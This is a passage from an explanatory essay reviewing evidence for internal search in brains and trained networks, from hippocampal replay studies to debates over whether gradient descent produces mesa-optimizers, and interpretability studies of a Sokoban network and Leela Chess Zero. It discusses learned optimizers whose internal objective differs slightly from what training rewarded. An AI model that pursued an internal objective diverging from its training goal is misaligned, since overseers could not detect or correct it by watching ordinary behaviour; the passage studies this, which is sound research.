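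Kuperwajs and colleagues report that later studies found intervals of 40 to 200 milliseconds and linked such sequences to planning, both when people make a choice and when they receive a reward. But fast sequences also occur when people are not choosing what to do. *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* (2023) used MEG to study 20 people as they worked out how an object was constructed. The researchers proposed that the brain uses replay to test hypotheses about the present as well as the future.

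In *Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex*, He, Wang and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients with epilepsy and linked ripples to sequences during similar construction tasks. This brings the human evidence closer to the work on rats, because most replay in rats occurs during ripples.

A slower process seems closer to what people experience as thinking ahead. *Consolidation of Sequential Planning* (2024) reports signs of step-by-step simulation in MEG recordings. Kuperwajs and colleagues put the pace at about 800 milliseconds per state, so simulating five steps would take about four seconds. The signals came from the front of the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus. When the researchers tested people again a week later, they found stronger signs of simulation in the prefrontal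 cortex.

In the task described in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026), people learned a loop of nine objects, each with a colour and a category. They then received offers that specified a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the trip. For example, if animals earned points, each animal along the way added 2 and every other object subtracted 1, so a trip past two animals and one piece of fruit was worth 3. An offer's value depended on the combination of the starting object and both features, so people had to follow the loop to calculate it.

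The evidence that people predicted outcomes step by step is therefore fairly strong, at least for those whose choices already looked model-based, since the researchers looked for the sequences in this group. The task provides less evidence about comparing plans, because the loop ran in one direction and each offer had only one possible path. People had to judge how good that path was, but they didn't have to search for a better one. In the 2026 study, the researchers also trained an artificial network on the task, and its activity resembled the human recordings. A trained network can therefore reproduce the pattern, but the resemblance alone can't establish that people use the same computation.

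### A network that learns when to simulate

Two years before the spacetime attractor, *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) presented a network that can pause to simulate a sequence of future actions and states, called a rollout. The network has 20 seconds in each 4 × 4 maze to find a hidden reward and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points.

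1. It receives its position, the layout of the walls, its last action and reward, and the time elapsed.
2. It chooses either to move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or to run a rollout, which takes 120.
3. In a rollout, it picks an imagined action from its own policy, predicts where this leads and repeats the process. It stops after eight actions or when it reaches the place where it believes the reward is.
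4. It receives the imagined actions as new input, along with whether they reached the reward.
5. It chooses again whether to move or run another rollout.

A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. The researchers built in the ability to run rollouts, but the network had to learn when to run them and how to use the results. After eight million training episodes, they froze the weights, as Wang and colleagues had done.

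The trained network ran rollouts at about 30% of its steps. When the researchers made it run more of them before setting out, it reached the reward in fewer moves. The benefit was much smaller when they withheld the rollouts' results from the network, so the extra processing time did not explain it. The network became more likely to take a rollout's first action if that rollout reached the reward, and less likely if it failed. The network also earned less reward when the researchers kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing.

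Jensen and colleagues compared the network with 94 people who did the same task online. People thought for longer, and the network ran more rollouts, when they were far from the reward and before the first move of a trip. The match was much weaker for individual decisions. The network's probability of running a rollout correlated with people's thinking time at 0.19, while distance to the reward alone correlated at 0.27. After the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, so it predicts only a little about thinking time that distance does not.

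They also reanalysed Widloski and Foster's rat recordings. Like the network's rollouts, the replays avoided walls and tended to lead to the goal. The rat's next move matched the first step of a replay more often when the replay reached the goal than when it did not. This difference was not significant on trials when the rat did not know where the reward was. Unlike people, the rats did not pause longer when they were farther from the goal, perhaps because they could plan while eating and during a delay between rewards without losing extra time.

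When the network runs several different rollouts before moving, it passes all four tests. It represents several routes, predicts their results with a learned model, checks whether each reaches the reward, and adjusts its choice accordingly, even when the reward is in a new place. When it runs only one rollout, it resembles Klein's fire commander checking a single idea. The designers built in the simulation mechanism, so the result shows that gradient descent can teach a network when to search, but not that it would produce search in a network without that mechanism.

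### Scores and causes

The third test is the hardest to pass in both animals and people. Rat recordings mostly show which places the cells represent, not how good the rat expects those places to be. A replay that ends at food may include an assessment of the route, but the food's position alone doesn't show that it does. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a game against a computer opponent, and their brain activity was related to the values of individual branches of a decision tree. This is evidence that people scored the branches, but it doesn't show that they did so by simulating one branch after another.

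These experiments also have not shown that a particular simulated path causes a particular choice. Pfeiffer and Foster cite research in which electrical stimulation disrupted ripples in awake rats. The rats had trouble with choices that depended on working memory, but not those that depended on a fixed memory of the task. This suggests that activity during ripples matters for some choices. But the stimulation disrupted whatever the cells were representing, so the rats may have lost a memory they needed rather than a comparison of options. A better experiment would change the replay of one path and check whether the rat became more or less likely to take it.

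These gaps help explain why *Planning in the brain* concluded in 2022 that the data could not settle the details of the brain's planning algorithm. For instance, a planner could simulate one complete route after another, or repeatedly extend whichever partial route looked best. Brief sequences of brain activity representing places ahead of an animal would fit either method.

In February 2026, Kuperwajs and colleagues called it an open question whether fast and slow simulations have different roles in planning. The rat studies of 2025 and 2026 clarify how replay relates to recent movement and the coming destination, but they do not identify the scores that a search would use. The recordings support the claim that brains represent places and events beyond the present, using knowledge of how they connect. It remains plausible that animals or people choose by comparing these simulations, but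 no experiment described here has shown all four parts of that process together in a living brain.

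## Whether gradient descent favours internal search

Even if people search, a network trained on the same tasks might not. Gradient descent selects for performance, and a network can perform well by searching, by storing good responses or by combining the two. The best-known argument that training will sometimes favour search is that a procedure for working out good actions can be much shorter than a list of them.

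### The compression argument

Some tasks require a complicated policy, but training methods tend to favour simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search can reconcile the two, because the network only has to contain a way of generating the policy. A network that searches can also discover the important features of its surroundings as it runs, so it needs to store less about them in advance.

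A traveller in a maze of 10 × 10 squares may start on any square and have to reach any other, so there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of start and goal. A table could store the best next move for each pair. With four possible directions, each entry takes two bits, so the table takes 19,800 bits. The traveller looks up a move, makes it and looks up the next.

A path-finding routine stores a map instead. The map takes 180 bits, one for each place where a wall could stand between neighbouring squares. Suppose the routine's instructions take another 1,000 bits. The routine lists the squares one move from the start, then those two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal, recording how it reached each square. The table below compares the two methods and adds a maze of 100 × 100 squares.

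| | Table, 10 × 10 | Routine, 10 × 10 | Table, 100 × 100 | Routine, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage (bits) | 19,800 | 1,180 | 199,980,000 | 20,800 |
| Working memory (bits) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Steps before the first move | 1 | up to 400 | 1 | up to 40,000 |

The routine saves more storage as the maze grows, but it also takes more steps. If the walls change on every trip and the traveller can see them, even the small maze has 2¹⁸⁰ possible layouts, and each would need its own table. The routine would still need only 1,000 bits of instructions.

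Hubinger and colleagues consider a simpler case with one maze, one start and one goal. A list of moves takes two bits per move, so a route of more than 500 moves would take more storage than the search routine's instructions. If training selected strongly enough for short programs, it might produce a network that could solve any maze after seeing only one. They expect the effect to be strongest when details vary but the same strategy works throughout, as in chess. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few rules give perfect play, and a network that has to memorise random labels has no structure to exploit.

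They also argue from the variety of situations a network meets. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can apply P bits in total, and there are N situations that each need a completely different policy. If the network applies x bits of its own search in each situation, and training has to spend f(x) bits to build that ability, the total for each situation is

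(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide the effort left after building search into the network among all N situations, while the network can direct all its search at the one it faces. An extra bit of search is therefore worth having if training uses fewer than N bits to produce it. For illustration, suppose training has P = 10,000 bits in total and uses f(x) = 10x² of them to give the network x bits of search. With 20 situations, the best x is 1, which raises the total optimization per situation only from 500 bits to 500.5. With 400 situations, the best x is 20, which raises it from 25 bits to 35.

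Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It probably overstates the case for search, because real situations are often similar enough that a good rule of thumb can cover many of them. They also point out that many developers at the time used far more computation to train networks than to run them, which favours doing the optimization during training.

### Short programs and cheap programs

Vendrov objects in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that a program's length doesn't measure how much computation it takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order. For ten items, this takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles. Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and he thinks this leads people to expect search where training would not produce it.

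The amount of computation a network can use is usually fixed before training. Vendrov imagines limits of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training then adjusts the weights towards the best approximate solution within those limits. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better direct policy, which might consist of many overlapping rules of thumb. In the maze, the path-finding routine saves permanent storage, which is plentiful in a network with billions of weights, but it uses more steps and working memory, which are scarce.

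He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. A direct policy has no shortcuts there, so search has little disadvantage by comparison, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. His argument also allows for goal-directed networks that don't search, so training could produce something like an elaborate thermostat.

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth argues that training prefers short programs because a compact policy leaves more weights free to vary. Suppose a network has 20 weights, each of which can be 0 or 1. A policy that needs particular values for 10 of them leaves the other 10 free, so 1,024 settings produce it, while only 32 settings produce a policy that needs particular values for 15. A process that picked at random among settings that work would be 32 times as likely to find the more compact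 policy.

In reply to a similar argument, Vendrov said that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, which is not the same as having a short description. His example was a model consisting of a single square grid of numbers, which it uses to transform its input. In general, the shortest description of its behaviour is the list of those numbers. Some grids behave more simply because they discard part of the input, but a random choice would almost never find one.

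### What simplicity means in a trained network

Mathematical work since then suggests that the answer depends on whether the network can reuse its own parts. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights with limited precision. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for some function, then for large K the smallest norm of a network that computes it is approximately

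K / log₂ K

in units based on the smallest possible non-zero weight. For a program of about a million bits, this comes to roughly 52,000. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, so this result gives them a reason to expect short programs after all. For the best possible network of this kind, Vendrov's contrast between small weights and short programs largely disappears.

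The result sets no limit on how long the network may run, and it does not establish that gradient descent will find the network with the smallest norm. It also doesn't support Wentworth's counting argument. When Musat considered very large looped networks with random weights, either almost none had a small norm or almost all failed to produce any output.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) links a related measure of weight size, for networks without loops, to circuit size, the number of elementary operations in a circuit. Minimising this measure finds a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the size of the smallest circuit that would do the job. Many tasks that can be done by a short program can also be done by a small circuit, but a short program that has to run for a long time, as search programs often do, may need a large one.

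In the maze example, a circuit can't reuse its parts, so it needs separate ones for every round of the search. Checking four sides of 100 squares for 30 rounds takes 12,000 checks, more than the 9,900 entries in the table, so search loses its advantage for a single small maze. But the same 12,000 checks would also find any route of up to 30 moves if the walls were different, while a table covering every arrangement of walls would be impractically large. Vendrov's exception for varied mazes therefore still holds when we count operations instead of program length.

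Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to discourage search, and conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. If they are right and training favours small circuits, ordinary networks without loops should seldom search. But they called the conjecture speculative, and varied mazes are an obvious place to look for a counterexample.

Training may also favour properties that have little to do with length or speed. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that Bayesian learning can favour one program over another even when both produce the same outputs. The preference depends on how errors in each part of a program affect its output. *Simple versus Short* points out that, in one setting, this includes a preference for programs that correct errors as they run. Learning could then favour a longer but more robust program over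 a shorter one. It is unclear whether this would help or hinder search, since one early mistake can ruin a long calculation, but a search can also include checks.

Some direct evidence suggests that networks favour functions that are easy to compress. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that more complex functions were less probable before any training. They measured complexity with a standard compression algorithm that looks for repeated patterns. Such an algorithm can easily miss a short program whose output looks irregular, so the finding provides little evidence about search.

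Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that deep learning has a bias towards simple functions, but consider the origin of this bias an open problem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, warn that researchers use "simplicity" for several different properties of trained networks and treat them as instances of one familiar principle. They are discussing why networks perform well on new data, but the same mistake is easy to make with the compression argument. That argument requires a preference for short programs, so evidence of a preference for small weights or smooth functions does not support it unless someone shows that these properties are linked to short programs.

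### Search that avoids most of the work

Wentworth also replies that Vendrov is thinking of an inefficient kind of search. A planner can ignore some of the constraints on a problem, solve the easier version and use the answer as a guide. For example, if it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, whose length estimates the distance remaining. Suppose the 10 × 10 maze has no walls, the start is in the middle of the left edge and the goal is nine squares to its right. The simple path-finding routine may have to explore from 65 squares to find the goal, while A* explores from only nine because it uses the straight-line estimate, though walls would reduce this advantage.

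This method works for many kinds of problem, and the guides it produces often work for many goals. Straight-line distance is useful for any destination, and a busy person can start by looking for a free slot whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. A network that learned such guides would not need a separate set for each goal. It could also save the answers to recurring problems.

Wentworth also argues that search is useful for solving the smaller problems within a larger search. A person planning a long journey has to plan each leg, and can use the same method for each. A network with one general search routine can use it for every smaller problem, which takes less storage than a separate routine for each. This favours a routine that accepts different goals, even if the network as a whole only ever has one goal.

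But an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, can't easily reuse a routine within a calculation. NicholasKees and janus point out that information moves through its layers in one direction and that each layer has its own weights. If the network needs to evaluate a position at five successive points in a calculation, training has to produce five evaluators. Recursive search then loses much of the advantage it would get from reusing one evaluator. Wentworth's argument is more convincing for networks that can reuse their weights. It implies a planner that can take on new goals, which may or may not compare several candidates.

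### Direct and amortized optimization

Much of this dispute is about when the optimization takes place. Direct optimization works out a good action for the situation at hand, while amortized optimization learns a function beforehand that goes straight from situations to actions:

direct: action = the a that maximises U(s, a)

amortized: action = f(s), where training has brought f(s) close to a good action in many example situations

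Here s is the situation, a is a possible action and U is its score. A programmer could fill in the table for the 10 × 10 maze by running the path-finding routine once from each square, which takes up to 40,000 checks. Each later trip saves up to 400 checks, so after about 100 trips the table has saved as many checks as it took to build.

A direct optimizer can improve its answer by spending more time on it, and it can respond to a new situation with an action it has never taken before. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power. A program that relies on an amortized policy may have to learn from millions of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions depends on how well the policy generalises. The two methods also work well together. AlphaGo used trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to compare the moves.

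People also seem to combine direct optimization with amortized knowledge. They rely mostly on amortized knowledge when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and can plan more directly when a task is new and worth the effort. In plan-until-habit, a person plans a few steps ahead by direct optimization, then uses amortized values to estimate what follows. Programs like AlphaGo combine the two in a fixed way, whereas people can shift the balance to suit the task.

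Gradient descent always amortizes, in the sense that it fits a function to many examples before anyone uses the function. That function might contain a direct optimizer if calculating the answer is the best way to get it right across all the examples. Whether the network can carry out that calculation depends on its design.

### From evolution and brains to networks

The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold about six billion bits. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and Musat cites estimates of four to five bits for each. The genome is therefore tens of thousands of times too small to specify every connection, so evolution could pass on only compact instructions for building a brain. Hubinger and colleagues think this limit pushed evolution towards search, as does Vendrov. Gradient descent sets every weight directly and has no such limit, which makes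 search less likely in networks than in people. Vendrov adds that future training methods might have a similar limit, for instance if many distant computers trained a network together over slow links.

One critic thought the argument from the genome's limited size overstated the genome's role, because people could hardly have been so successful without search. That success suggests search is useful, but it doesn't explain why evolution found it. The genome's limited size also favours any other compact way of producing good behaviour, such as a general ability to learn. Most of the detail in a brain's connections comes from learning within a lifetime, which changes the connections directly, as gradient descent changes weights.

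Human search is therefore better evidence about networks if children acquire it through experience than if evolution built it in. Acquiring it through experience would show that a process much more like gradient descent can produce search, whereas the bottleneck may explain search that evolved. Brains still differ from most networks in how they learn, and experiments on adults who already plan can't distinguish between these origins.

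People also learn ways of planning from one another. Vendrov suspects that humans have been more successful than other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge, not because they are especially good at search. Inherited knowledge reduces the need for search in both people and networks. But human writing also contains examples of people weighing options, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people who optimize may require machinery that the network could use for itself. Training on human text could therefore make internal search either more or less likely.

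Brains are also recurrent, so activity can pass through the same circuits many times. A person can therefore simulate one step after another with the same neurons, and keep going if the problem is hard. This makes search more practical for a brain than for a network that must answer in a single pass.

A single pass through a transformer has a fixed depth, which makes long searches difficult. If each layer could carry out one round of the maze search, 20 layers would not be enough for a route of 30 moves. However, searching from both ends at once would take only 15 rounds, and each layer can process many squares in parallel. Fixed depth therefore restricts long chains of dependent steps more than it restricts comparing many candidates a few steps ahead.

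The limit applies to one pass, and language models usually make many. When a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, it applies the same weights again for each new piece of text and can refer back to what it has written. Musat treats this as a form of looping and cites proofs that it allows a transformer, in principle, to perform any computation. Looping favours search because it removes the cap on serial steps and lets the model reuse a routine. Letting a model compute for longer before each answer also weakens the old reason for doing nearly all the optimization in training.

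Evolution and gradient descent both work by small changes, which is an obstacle to developing search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place, in which case gradient descent might never reach it. Evolution did produce brains that can search, so the obstacle can be overcome. Search may also be able to develop gradually, because a network with good stored value estimates can gain from looking one step ahead, and then from looking two.

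### When to expect search

Together, these arguments predict search under fairly specific conditions. Situations have to vary too much for stored responses to cover them, while the rules connecting actions to outcomes stay stable enough to learn. Rough answers have to be noticeably worse than calculated ones. The network also needs enough serial steps and working memory, preferably with a way to reuse the same weights, and each early version of the search has to improve performance enough for gradient descent to keep it. Limiting the network's size or penalising its weights would help, most clearly in a network with loops.

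Search outside the network can make search inside it less necessary. In AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, a tree search written by the designers can do much of the comparison between possible moves. But training also teaches the network to imitate the search's results, which could favour internal search. Vendrov expected that AlphaZero's network did not search on its own, but he was less sure of this than he was about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. He thought it very unlikely that AlphaStar compared many possibilities before acting.

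These arguments don't give a probability that a given network searches, because nobody has measured how hard it is for gradient descent to build a search routine, the f(x) in the toy model. They do imply different results for different designs. A network that is always given the same small maze should mostly learn stored responses. One that is given a new maze each time and answers in a single pass may learn a short, parallel search, and should start to fail when the route is longer than its layers can follow. If a network can loop and has learned a general search routine, more time to run should let it solve longer mazes than those it was trained on.

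## What has been found inside networks that play games

Games are convenient for testing these predictions because the rules are fixed and researchers can work out which future moves are good, then look for those moves inside the network. They have studied two networks in particular detail. One solves Sokoban puzzles by applying the same weights repeatedly, and it learned without copying a search program. The other picks chess moves in a single pass and learned by imitating the results of a tree search.

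### Probes, patching and ablation

While a network processes an input, its layers produce numbers called activations. A probe is a small program, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a particular fact from these activations, such as where a piece will move two turns from now. The probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, so researchers train the same kind of probe on the board position alone, or on a network with random weights, and check that it does much worse. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

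Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in one of its parts. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, such as a chess position with and without a certain pawn. They then copy the activations of one small part from the second run into the first and let the network finish. If the output changes a lot, it depended on information in that part. Ablation is a simpler method in which researchers remove a part, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measure how much worse the network does. Either change can also hurt performance just by disturbing the network, so researchers compare its effect with that of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

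The most convincing experiments alter a supposed plan and predict what the network will do instead. Research on replay in rats lacks this kind of experiment, but it is possible in an artificial network because researchers can set any activation to any value.

### A Sokoban network with no built-in search

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels with a model-free algorithm, without giving it a tree search or a model of the rules. The network has three layers, each holding a grid of activations that matches the board. It runs through the layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

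After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of new levels. Networks with a built-in planning procedure did worse under the same conditions. One with a tree structure, related to TreeQN, solved 57%, and one that simulates future moves solved 84%. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, so most levels evidently don't require recurrence.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and saw little reason to deny that a network plans if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. One of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from time to think, so they held the player still at the start of a level and let the network keep running. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and measured a gain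 of 4.7% from six extra steps. The gain was larger on levels with long solutions. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid layout, gained nothing.

The improvement is modest, but a network that only looked up a stored response would not benefit from extra time. The setting also meets most of the conditions under which search should emerge, according to the arguments about training: levels vary endlessly, the rules stay the same, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and the network can reuse its weights.

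### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes on each square of the grid. One kind predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, and the other did the same for the player's own movements. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, yet they far outperformed probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at once. In some levels, a direct route appeared first and was replaced by a longer one that worked.

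They then rewrote the plan. A probe scores each direction by multiplying the activations on a square, g, by a list of weights, w, and adding up the products. Adding w to the activations therefore raises that direction's score:

w · (g + w) = w · g + |w|²

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They added the weights for "never" on squares of the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they changed the player's planned path this way, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Changing the planned box routes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of about the same size succeeded in at most 34%.

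That test used simple levels made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated it in 2024 on standard difficult levels and got weaker effects. Changing a box's planned direction changed the actual push about half the time, and in 82.5% of cases if any of the three other directions counted as success. Some failures look sensible, because the network tended not to follow changes that would have trapped a box against a wall. When the researchers stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. Their probe also predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

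In the same study, the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduced its reward. It did this mostly in the first few moves, and its plan changed about 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Holding the player still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to wait for a small penalty, it waited instead of circling. The network had apparently learned to delay acting until its plan was ready.

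### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each a separate grid of activations laid over the board. Many of them stand for a direction. If the "box right" channel is strongly active on a square, the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. The researchers call these path channels, and the network's plans take shape in them.

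1. The network detects boxes, targets and the player, and activates path channels on the squares next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece of route by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Going straight on gets more weight than turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them.
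4. A negative activation at the end of a route spreads back along it. The route weakens, and a different one can grow from an earlier square.
5. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other until one is left.
6. A last set of channels picks out the next move from the finished route.

The fourth step works like backtracking in an ordinary search program. In one large level, a route growing back from a target went up to a wall, turned right and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back to the first junction, and the route grew from there in a different direction until it met the one coming from the box. Forcing the activation at the wall to be positive made the network plan a route straight through it.

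Some invented numbers show how the competition in the fifth step can turn a slight preference into a firm choice. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.52 and "right" has 0.48. On each pass, a direction's new strength is 1.5 times its old one minus half its rival's. The gap then doubles every time:

| Pass | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
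| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the real network, the researchers gave a box two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but within a couple of moves only one remained active. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Separate long-term channels hold moves for later, so a plan can send two boxes over the same square in different directions without the second move interfering with the first.

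To check that plans are stored in these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory of 59 path channels at each step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board and the other channels. The network solved 57.6% fewer levels. When they wiped the other 37 channels instead, it solved 10.5% fewer. Part of this difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, and the network still solved 41.3% fewer levels.

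They also rewrote channels and counted how often the network switched to another move they were aiming for.

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box moves, with the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
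| Player moves, with the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, since those channels feed almost directly into the output. The score for box path channels is more informative because, although it is only slightly better than the probe's, the researchers got it by reading single channels, without training anything to find the plan. Player path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

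With a different output stage, the network can play on boards larger than those it trained on, and it solved long zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares. At 16 × 16 it failed however long it ran, because the signal faded as the route grew. Understanding the mechanism made it possible to fix this: multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. More running time therefore helps a looping network only on problems its learned routine can handle.

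The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points, and all four developed the same main parts. The competition between directions had appeared by 19 million of the two billion training steps. In these networks, even a search that extends a route by only one or two squares may already help, although Hubinger and colleagues feared that a half-built search would be useless.

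### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network settles the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They use "agentic" to exclude networks that solve a problem such as regression internally but don't act in pursuit of a goal. A year earlier, an overlapping team had reported, with low confidence, that the same network does not search. That team used a definition of search close to the four tests, and found no sign of several plans at once and no representation of how good each plan was. The thinking time a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions A* had to examine.

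The later work fills the first of these gaps. In the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both until one suppresses the other, so it has candidates, at least for parts of a plan. It also predicts outcomes, since the weights that extend a route encode which square a push leads to, and the negative activations mark impossible pushes. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game, even though its training method is supposedly model-free.

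Scoring is the weak point. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path channel to a value, since it rises near targets, falls near obstacles and decides between competing routes. But it doesn't estimate reward, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the strengths don't reflect a route's length at all. The network normally takes the shorter route because it connects first. To show this, the researchers gave the network two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

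The network does well on the fourth test, within limits. Interventions show that its choice follows the path channels, and its plan changes when the boxes and targets are placed elsewhere. In this respect it resembles A*. But its goal is always to put boxes on targets, and nobody has shown that it could plan for a different kind of goal without retraining.

"Mesa-optimizer" therefore fits if a winning activation counts as the best score on an objective inside the network. This stretches Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the objective be explicit. The mechanism is closer to how the spacetime attractor settles than to a program that adds up the value of each plan and compares the totals. Even so, the network has something like the property that worried Hubinger and colleagues, in that it plans internally and what it favours differs slightly from what its training rewarded. The difference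 is harmless here, and nobody would have noticed it by watching ordinary play.

The researchers also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan the network follows. They could not interpret 21 of the channels.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. Researchers have studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and in a single pass it plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The developers trained its policy to match the share of visits that the tree search gave to each move. Unlike in the Sokoban case, the network learned to reproduce answers that came from search.

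*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of move before the knight has moved.

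To test this, they patched one square at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. Patching the square of the third move (the player's second) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the squares of the first move and the altered piece, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

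A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. When the third move was by a rook, for example, the researchers stopped "rook heads" from carrying information out of the rook's new square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

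Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence that a chess-playing network represents later moves and uses them to choose the first. They studied hard tactical puzzles, which they picked because look-ahead was likely there, so their results are little guide to quiet positions. They followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares lines.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

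*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square usually had a noticeable effect. Probes detected something about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so it seems to be near the limit. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from later moves, and it responds more to the pattern of squares in the sequence than to how far off the move is. This suggests that the network applies the same mechanism at several points in a line. A different head contributes more in positions that don't lead to checkmate.

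Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Patching the first move of one line made the other line's first move more likely, as expected in any system that has to divide its probability between them. But patching the third move of one line often had the same effect, so the network's probability of starting one line depended partly on later moves in the other.

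Probes can read the opponent's replies from the network, but patching the squares of those replies has no clear effect when they differ from the squares of the player's own moves. This is surprising, because a player who searches has to consider what the opponent will do. The reply is forced in many of these puzzles, though, so the network may have little to compute.

Cruz concludes that the results can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned to spot a knight sacrifice followed by a rook check might also store information on both squares and link them. The same issue came up in a discussion of the forum post *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, where one participant who had argued for a look-ahead structure in Leela did not know what it would mean to classify the network as doing one or the other. The four tests make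 the question more definite. The network represents several lines and at least some of their consequences, but nobody has found a score attached to each line, or changed the rules or the aim of the game to see whether the network's choices adjust.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Look-ahead inside a network determines its choice of move less reliably than the first studies suggested. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations of each layer straight into Leela's output stage to see which move the network would have made if it had stopped there. In one puzzle, early layers ranked greedy captures highest, the ninth ranked checks highest, and only the final output ranked the winning knight sacrifice first. In many others, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final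 output did not.

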